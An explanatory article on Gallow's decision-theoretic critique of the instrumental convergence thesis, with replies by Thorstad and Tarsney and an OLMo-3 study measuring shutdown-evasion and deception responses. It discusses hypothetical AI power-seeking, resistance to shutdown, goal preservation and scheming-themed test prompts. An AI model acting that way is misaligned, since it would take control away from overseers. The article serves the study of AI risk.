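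Gallow also lets the worlds include which act Sia chose. If Sia loves calculating the digits of pi, it might prefer not to take a break to turn humanity into computer parts, and Gallow thinks a realistic analysis shouldn't rule this out. Earlier mathematical work, by Alexander Turner and colleagues among others, used coarser descriptions that leave the act out. Suppose that for every outcome Sia has an act certain to produce it, plus one further act with unpredictable results. If Sia cares only about outcomes, the unpredictable act can never be the single best choice. If Sia can also care about how an outcome comes about, it might prefer the unpredictable act because it enjoys the surprise.

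### What follows for a single choice

Sia ranks acts by expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

P_A(W) is Sia's credence in W on the supposition that it does A. EDT and CDT interpret that supposition differently, but Gallow's results hold on either reading.

The central result is that for any two acts A and B with different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. Gallow's proof is technical, but the basic idea is to reflect Sia's desires about the average, so that a world valued 3 points above it is instead valued 3 points below. The reflected desires are just as likely as the originals, and they reverse Sia's preference between A and B. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer seizing the power grid to taking up gardening as the reverse. It also follows that no single act in a one-off choice has more than an even chance of being Sia's favourite, because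 the favourite has to beat every rival.

With three or more acts, though, some can be likelier favourites than others. Suppose the value of every world comes from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Then EU(A) also has a normal distribution with mean μ, and its standard deviation is:

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

If A is certain to lead to one world, the standard deviation of A's expected utility equals σ. If A might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, it is half that, because high and low values tend to average out. An act that leaves less to chance therefore has a more widely spread expected utility, so it ranks both highest and lowest more often. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

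This is a bias in Gallow's sense, which requires only that one of n acts have a better than 1/n chance. He sees no reason to think the bias favours the items on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement might even leave more to chance, since Sia can't easily predict what it will choose once it is cleverer.

One reader suggested that the bias would favour getting rid of other agents, because a world without them would be more predictable. Gallow replied that the predictability of the world afterwards isn't enough, because a plan to eliminate humanity also has to account for how humans respond, and people are less predictable when someone is trying to kill them. He added that an act favoured by a bias can still be very unlikely. His example in the paper is that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

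Gallow also proves a lower bound. In a choice among n acts, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. This is because each act has an even chance of beating any one rival, and beating some rivals makes it more likely to beat the rest. The guarantee soon becomes very weak, falling below one in a thousand with eleven acts.

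### Choices made in sequence

Bostrom's argument is mostly about getting into a better position for later, so looking at one-off choices can't settle whether it works. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and plans around that, while a *resolute* chooser picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks worthwhile.

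Gallow illustrates the difference with a Newcomb problem about paperclips. An infallible predictor has given Sia 100 paperclips if it expected Sia to hand 1 back. Before deciding whether to hand it back, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Suppose Sia follows EDT. It will hand the paperclip back if it doesn't know the prediction, since doing so is evidence that it received the 100, but will keep the paperclip if it does know. A sophisticated Sia foresees this, gives up 90 to avoid hearing the prediction and ends up with 9 paperclips. A resolute Sia gives up nothing at the start, hands back 1 anyway and ends up with 99.

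The earlier results also hold for a resolute Sia, with complete plans in place of acts. A sophisticated Sia needs separate treatment, and in that case Gallow finds some support for Bostrom.

Suppose Sia can keep its present desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If Sia cares only about the prizes, changing can never be better. Half the time Sia prefers *a* and doesn't mind either way, and half the time it prefers *b* and wants to keep its desires. If Sia may also care about the change itself, there are three outcomes it could reach:

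| Sia's first choice | What it can end up with |
|---|---|
| Keep its desires | *a* with the old desires, or *b* with the old desires |
| Change its desires | *a* with the new desires |

Gallow says only that Sia is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. An exact figure, which isn't in the paper, follows if the values of the three outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and two of the three require keeping the old desires, so Sia keeps them with probability 2/3.

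The same figures would apply to any act that tied Sia to *a*, such as signing a contract. The bias in this example is therefore towards keeping options open, and it counts against changing desires because doing so rules one out. Gallow expects the mechanism to apply to many other decisions, but not all. For example, if Sia's only goal is to have someone press a button, and new desires would make it press the button more often, it should change its desires.

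His other sequential case, Take or Wait, applies the mechanism to prizes alone. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes and Sia must take the last if it gets that far. If the values are again independent and come from the same distribution, Sia waits on the first day with probability 9/10 (also not a figure from the paper). This holds for a resolute Sia because nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting, and for a sophisticated Sia because it takes the first prize only if that prize beats the other nine.

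### More choices and survival

Gallow argues that Sia won't necessarily want to stay alive, even though it can't make choices once it is dead. The counterexample is Russian roulette. At each stage, Sia can either take a safe option, which guarantees its survival and ends the game, or play a round with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again.

Suppose the game lasts at most ten rounds, a limit added here to make the counting easy. There are then eleven plans, one for each number of rounds from zero to ten, and only the plan to play zero rounds avoids the gun. Gallow asks us to imagine a resolute Sia that is equally likely to choose any plan. It will play at least one round with probability 10/11, and if it plans to play all ten, it has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving.

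Treating the plans as equally likely is a simplification. The safe plan leaves nothing to chance, so with normally distributed desires it would do somewhat better than 1 in 11. The example still shows that a bias towards acts that *might* lead to more choices differs from a bias towards acts that *guarantee* more, but it doesn't show how often the two diverge. In most ordinary situations, staying alive is how you get to choose again. You would need a probability distribution over the decisions Sia might face to know which kind of case is typical, and Gallow says he knows of no natural one.

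A reader of the draft asked whether Sia must preserve itself in order to preserve its goals. Gallow answered that Sia's desires concern all of history, including what happens after its death, so they can be satisfied even if Sia no longer exists. Sia would no longer have those desires after dying, but it wouldn't have changed them.

### The objection from whole families of plans

The most probing exchange under *Instrumental Convergence?* began when a reader objected that none of Gallow's cases included an act like acquiring technology, and proposed one that did. In the reader's case, a list of 1,000 numbers describes the world, and Sia has a million steps to change them. At each step, it can change a number by 0.01 or improve its technology, which lets it change numbers by 0.1 from then on.

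Gallow replied that two biases oppose each other here. More plans may begin with an act that opens up later choices, but those plans also leave more to chance. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

The reader then removed both by stipulating that every act has a predictable result and that improving technology doesn't change the number of available acts. The reader compared a plan of a million small changes with a plan of one improvement followed by 999,999 large changes, and accepted that random desires are equally likely to favour either plan. But the reader argued that almost all of the *best* plans could still begin with the improvement, and that this is what people mean by instrumental convergence. Gallow did not answer this in the thread.

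The logical point is correct, and Take or Wait illustrates it. "Take the first prize" has an even chance of beating any other single plan, but nine times in ten the best plan begins with waiting. So even odds between particular plans can't by themselves refute the convergence thesis.

The technology example needs a further assumption, however. Suppose each complete history has its own value, drawn independently from the same distribution, and each first act leads to equally many histories. Then each first act is equally likely to begin the best history, and improving technology has no advantage. Large changes help only if similar histories have similar values, because then Sia has to change a lot to reach a much better history. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how one distributes the desires, not just "a little", as the reader conceded.

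The dispute is ultimately about Gallow's condition that you can infer nothing about one world's value from another's. Two readers objected to it directly. Under this condition, learning that Sia loves a world full of paperclips wouldn't help you predict whether it would love the same world with one paperclip moved an inch, and hardly anything we would recognise as a goal works like that.

Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could think of, chosen to be charitable to Bostrom, and said that anyone who disliked it should propose another. That is fair, since "most goals" has no meaning without a way to count goals. But another reader, who agreed with Gallow's conclusion, thought it arbitrary to select a goal at random at all. On this view, the only distribution that matters is the one that training AI systems actually produces. This seems right, because the orthogonality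 thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common each one is. Gallow's theorems therefore show that most of Bostrom's list doesn't follow from rationality and total ignorance of Sia's desires, but they leave open whether it would follow from the desires of real systems.

### Gallow's conclusion

Gallow calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false", with some grains of truth. He finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and accepts that it could lead Sia to resist being shut down by people who want to change its desires. But he doesn't think it follows that Sia would probably try to eliminate humanity, because people might threaten some of Sia's desires and help satisfy others. The bias towards more choices doesn't clearly favour eliminating us either, since a world with other deliberating agents may force more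 decisions on Sia than an empty one.

He concludes that these biases give at most weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. They may still be a reason to worry, but he doesn't think anyone can measure the danger by reasoning alone. He calls for empirical work on whether future AI systems are likely to have desires at all and, if so, what kinds.

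## After the institute's closure: the post in Los Angeles and the response to the paper

Gallow's fellowship in San Francisco ended in early August 2023. Five weeks later, on 12 September, Australian Catholic University sent staff its *Academic Draft Change Management Plan* (2023), which proposed closing his employer, the Dianoia Institute. According to Honi Soit, a student newspaper in Sydney, the university would replace the institute with four new philosophy posts, which its fifteen researchers could apply for. The plan would also cut jobs in history, political science and religious studies.

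The university's reasons were a forecast deficit of more than 30 million Australian dollars and its view that staff numbers in these subjects had grown out of proportion to student numbers (ACU, 2023). The institute had 14 full-time-equivalent continuing academics, compared with 6.4 in the School of Philosophy, which taught the undergraduates. ACU's *Academic Final Change Management Plan* (2023), which gives these figures, calls the institute's staff "a world-class collection of researchers" but adds that their research didn't inform the curriculum.

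The institute replied in *Statement by Dianoia Institute of Philosophy on Proposed ACU Change Plan*, published on Leiter Reports, that 13 philosophers faced redundancy, that spending on academic staff had been flat since 2017, and that the deficits began only in 2022, after a change of administration. Campaigners added, in *Updates from three Town Hall Meetings*, that the provost had conceded that $8 million of a forecast $38 million deficit was severance pay from earlier cuts. Flat spending is a good answer to the charge that the philosophers caused the deficit, but not to the point about student numbers. The university was itself responsible for those numbers, since it had recruited the philosophers to research-only jobs.

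The final plan of 12 October changed little. The university kept a post for the director, Stephen Finlay, and created five others, one more than in the draft. It abolished every other academic post in the institute, including three Senior Research Fellowships, the rank Gallow held. Daily Nous' *ACU Finalizes Plan to Close Dianoia Institute of Philosophy* (2023) reported nine dismissals instead of ten. The new posts involved teaching, and Finlay commented there that their holders would probably lose their guaranteed research funds. The plan's text lists three of the new posts as open at Gallow's level, but its table lists two. There is no record of whether Gallow applied for one.

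ACU let Finlay go in 2024 despite its earlier assurance, according to Daily Nous' *Finlay to Illinois at Urbana-Champaign*. The university's notice, *Professor Stephen Finlay*, said he had left "to pursue alternative opportunities".

The university's chancellor had said he hoped the university would take a leading role in legal and ethical frameworks for AI. In one of the protests, *Proposed cuts at ACU threaten work on Safe AI*, Littlejohn (2023) pointed out that the cuts would remove nearly everyone there who worked on ethical AI, including the Dianoia philosophers who had worked with the Center for AI Safety.

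### The University of Southern California

Gallow moved to the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles as Associate Professor of Philosophy, and probably started teaching there in autumn 2024. His entry in the directory of USC Dornsife, the university's college of letters, arts and sciences, is stamped 5 March 2024, and Leiter Reports (2024) listed him in August among philosophers changing jobs. The college's announcement, *New faculty members expand the scope of USC Dornsife's humanities this fall* (Crable), is undated, but the file path of its photograph points to August 2024. It also names Christina Dietz, another former Dianoia researcher.

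The announcement describes Gallow's work on probability, causation and responsibility and doesn't mention AI. His faculty profile lists the philosophy of artificial intelligence last among related interests. MINT Lab's page *J. Dimitri Gallow*, which lists him as a research affiliate, says more specifically that he is interested in the intersection of AI with rational choice theory and causal influence diagrams. Such diagrams show an agent's decisions, the facts it can't control and the things it values, with arrows for causal influence. Researchers use them to work out what an agent has an incentive to do. Neither page mentions a course or a public statement on AI, or gives the date his affiliation began.

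*Instrumental Divergence* appears to be Gallow's only substantial work on AI. *Philosophical Studies* published it online on 6 April 2024 and then in volume 182, dated July 2025. In his other recent papers, Gallow returns to his older subjects. One of these papers, which PhilPeople lists in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, is about chance.

### Thorstad: from useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most direct use of the paper. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from Gallow's distinction between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. He points out that Bostrom's own definition of convergence runs the two together, and that several later writers define the thesis as a claim about usefulness and then use it to predict behaviour. Thorstad separates three claims:

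- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Gallow denied that the first claim implies the second mostly because of the drawbacks and risks, whereas Thorstad's reason is that an agent can have several goals at once. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim is his main addition. Most people pursue some money but very few pursue world domination, so evidence that AI systems would seek *some* power is not yet evidence of catastrophe.

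Thorstad then examines the best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. If you shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states, then under most of the shuffled versions the agent does best by moving to where it can still reach more states, and so by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad borrows two of Gallow's points to block the next step, from keeping options open to disempowering people: other agents can add to your options, and a bias towards having options isn't a bias towards guaranteeing them.

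Thorstad's own counterexample, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in each of which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward assignments favour entering it. If that is right, developers have an easy fix for the danger. If it is wrong, because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

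Dreamland is also a problem for Gallow's argument, though Thorstad doesn't say so. If Sia can settle permanently in any of 10 states outside Dreamland or 990 inside it, and the values of these states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best state has a 99% chance of being inside Dreamland. The bias Gallow describes towards acts that allow more choices later depends on the same independence assumption. If similar states have similar values, much of that bias may disappear, just as Turner's result does.

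Thorstad is less convincing on current systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes one, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when working alone on a long task.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further than Gallow in challenging Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on the list.

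### Tarsney: when more power is always better

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks there is something right in the claim that Gallow and Thorstad attack. He notes that their arguments are mainly negative: they find no good argument that agents would seek power by default, but they don't show that agents wouldn't. He tries to supply such an argument.

Tarsney defines power by the range of *lotteries* (assignments of probabilities to final outcomes) that an agent can bring about. If L(t) is the set of lotteries available from position t, then t₁ gives more power than t₂ when L(t₂) is a proper subset of L(t₁). Because this definition doesn't refer to what the agent wants, it avoids Gallow's complaint, at least in the form Gallow gave it, that "power" can make the thesis trivial.

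He then treats the agent's goals as random, under three conditions: swapping the values of any outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals, no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and the chance that the agent values every outcome equally is zero.

Under these conditions, an agent choosing between two positions is more likely to pick the one with more power. If the stronger position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is certain to pick it. A small example (not Tarsney's) with three possible outcomes shows why. The weak position lets you raise any one outcome to a probability of 50 per cent, with 25 per cent for each of the others, while the strong position lets you raise any one to 90 per cent, with 5 per cent for each of the others. The strong position is better whichever outcome you like best, unless you like all three equally.

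Tarsney admits that the proofs are elementary, but thinks the results still matter. An agent that strictly prefers the strong position will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. The results also cover other items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened had it died, so survival adds to its available lotteries without removing any. Free information works the same way, because the agent can always ignore it.

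The weakness is that real choices seldom look like this. Most acts open some possibilities and close others, and then neither set of lotteries contains the other. Gallow's Russian roulette is such a case: the safe option guarantees survival but ends the game, so Tarsney's ranking is silent about it. He also proves that no definition of power can fill all the gaps. Here is his proof with four outcomes. One position lets you rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets you raise any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. The expected utilities are:

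| Position | Easy-to-please agent (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | Hard-to-please agent (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Boost one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad result, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good result. You can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing which kind is more common.

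The gaps matter less near the top of the scale. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent Tarsney considers, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He therefore thinks the thesis is most predictive for systems with a real chance of such power. It may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Gallow's remark that he isn't trying to become a billionaire is about this second kind of situation.

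Tarsney's assumptions differ from Gallow's in two ways. Gallow assumes that the value of one world tells you nothing about the value of another, while Tarsney allows any pattern of dependence that treats the outcomes alike. This makes his positive results harder to dismiss as products of an odd distribution. (He doesn't simply assume less, though, since Gallow doesn't require the values of different worlds to have the same distribution, only the same average and a symmetrical spread.)

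The larger difference is that Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, while Gallow's Sia can also care about how it reached them. For Sia, "paperclips after seizing power" and "paperclips without seizing power" are different worlds, so seizing power always rules out every world in which Sia never seized it. One set of lotteries then never contains the other, and absolute power is impossible. Tarsney concedes that this is arguably so if you divide outcomes finely enough. He also accepts that agents with preferences about their own acts would not be certain to choose more power. But he suspects they would still be more likely to, because someone ignorant of an agent's goals should think a dislike of seizing power no more likely than a liking for it.

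The two papers are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on whether AI systems will care about means as well as ends. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about". That is a fair warning to anyone reassured by Gallow's even odds, but Gallow's figure compares two particular acts. When many acts are available, the chance of any one of them can be far lower.

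Tarsney doesn't claim that an agent seeking power for itself would take it from others. If friends order a pizza and each will go along with whatever anyone suggests, they all have absolute power over the toppings. He expects conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves the conditions for conflict to later work.

### A test on a language model

Gallow had called for empirical work on the desires of future systems. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) cites him and offers some evidence on the related question of whether reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to express the kind of reasoning that Bostrom's thesis predicts.

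The researchers used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved at successive points in training. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a code test, decides whether an answer earns a reward. The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks, on themes such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

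| Checkpoint | Responses counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference pairs | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 (the peak) | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

Between the first checkpoint and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental responses on 13 tasks and started giving them on 3. The rate for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, though the researchers tested only its first and last stages.

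There are 76 tasks, so each one moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. The 95 per cent intervals for the smaller model's first and last checkpoints overlap slightly (16 to 36 and 5 to 20). Paired tests on the same tasks suggest that the decline is real, although the paper's abstract and body give different p-values (0.015 and 0.009 on one test, 0.03 and 0.02 on the other). A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of responses on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak, so the height of the peak is especially uncertain.

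Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the tone of the prompts explained the pattern. In one check, they removed a "harmful tone" component from the scores, and the average at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. This suggests that the procedure may have been unable to change the averages, in which case it tested nothing. They also don't address a possible problem with their cap on response length, which was 1,024, presumably in tokens (word fragments). That is short for a model that reasons at length before answering. If later checkpoints reason for longer, the cap would cut off more of their answers, which alone could lower the rate.

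The study also differs from what Gallow asked for. It measures what a model writes, which its authors say doesn't reveal an internal goal. Many of the prompts assign a goal, and some practically invite scheming. In one, the model must make a climate conference succeed and explain any steps that people "may not immediately notice". A low score on such a prompt could mean that the model isn't inclined to deceive, or only that it has learned not to write about deception.

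### Do trained systems have random desires?

One reader of Gallow's draft had objected that the desires produced by training matter, not a random draw. This does not count against Gallow, who granted Bostrom random desires for the sake of argument and thought the concession generous. Anyone who rejects random desires loses the argument that most possible goals lead to power-seeking, and needs another reason to expect it. Tarsney, equally careful, uses random goals to represent ignorance and says he has given no argument that the goals of real systems are anything like random.

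But the assumption may not be generous. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys for its own sake. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. A random draw from all possible desires would hardly ever produce that one. If training on long and varied tasks also made systems value money, computing power or staying switched on for their own sake, they would want such things more often than Gallow's Sia does. His theorems don't address that possibility, because they concern what Sia would pursue as a means.

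Thorstad doubts that examples from such simple systems carry over to language models, which have learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. More generally, he argues that an agent with decent values needn't have been lucky to get them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. You can describe a version of him with those values swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. The same may be true of an AI system that has had reasonably good training and can learn from it.

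That reply assumes that training works reasonably well, which is what people worried about alignment doubt. Tarsney puts their case more carefully than Bostrom did. He argues that if agents tend to seek power by default, it's hard to be very confident before deploying one that training has removed the tendency. This argument treats random goals only as a starting point, so it depends on how reliably training moves a system away from them. Tarsney is unsure how hard that will be. The OLMo-3 figures, though flawed, suggest that the amount of training matters a great deal.
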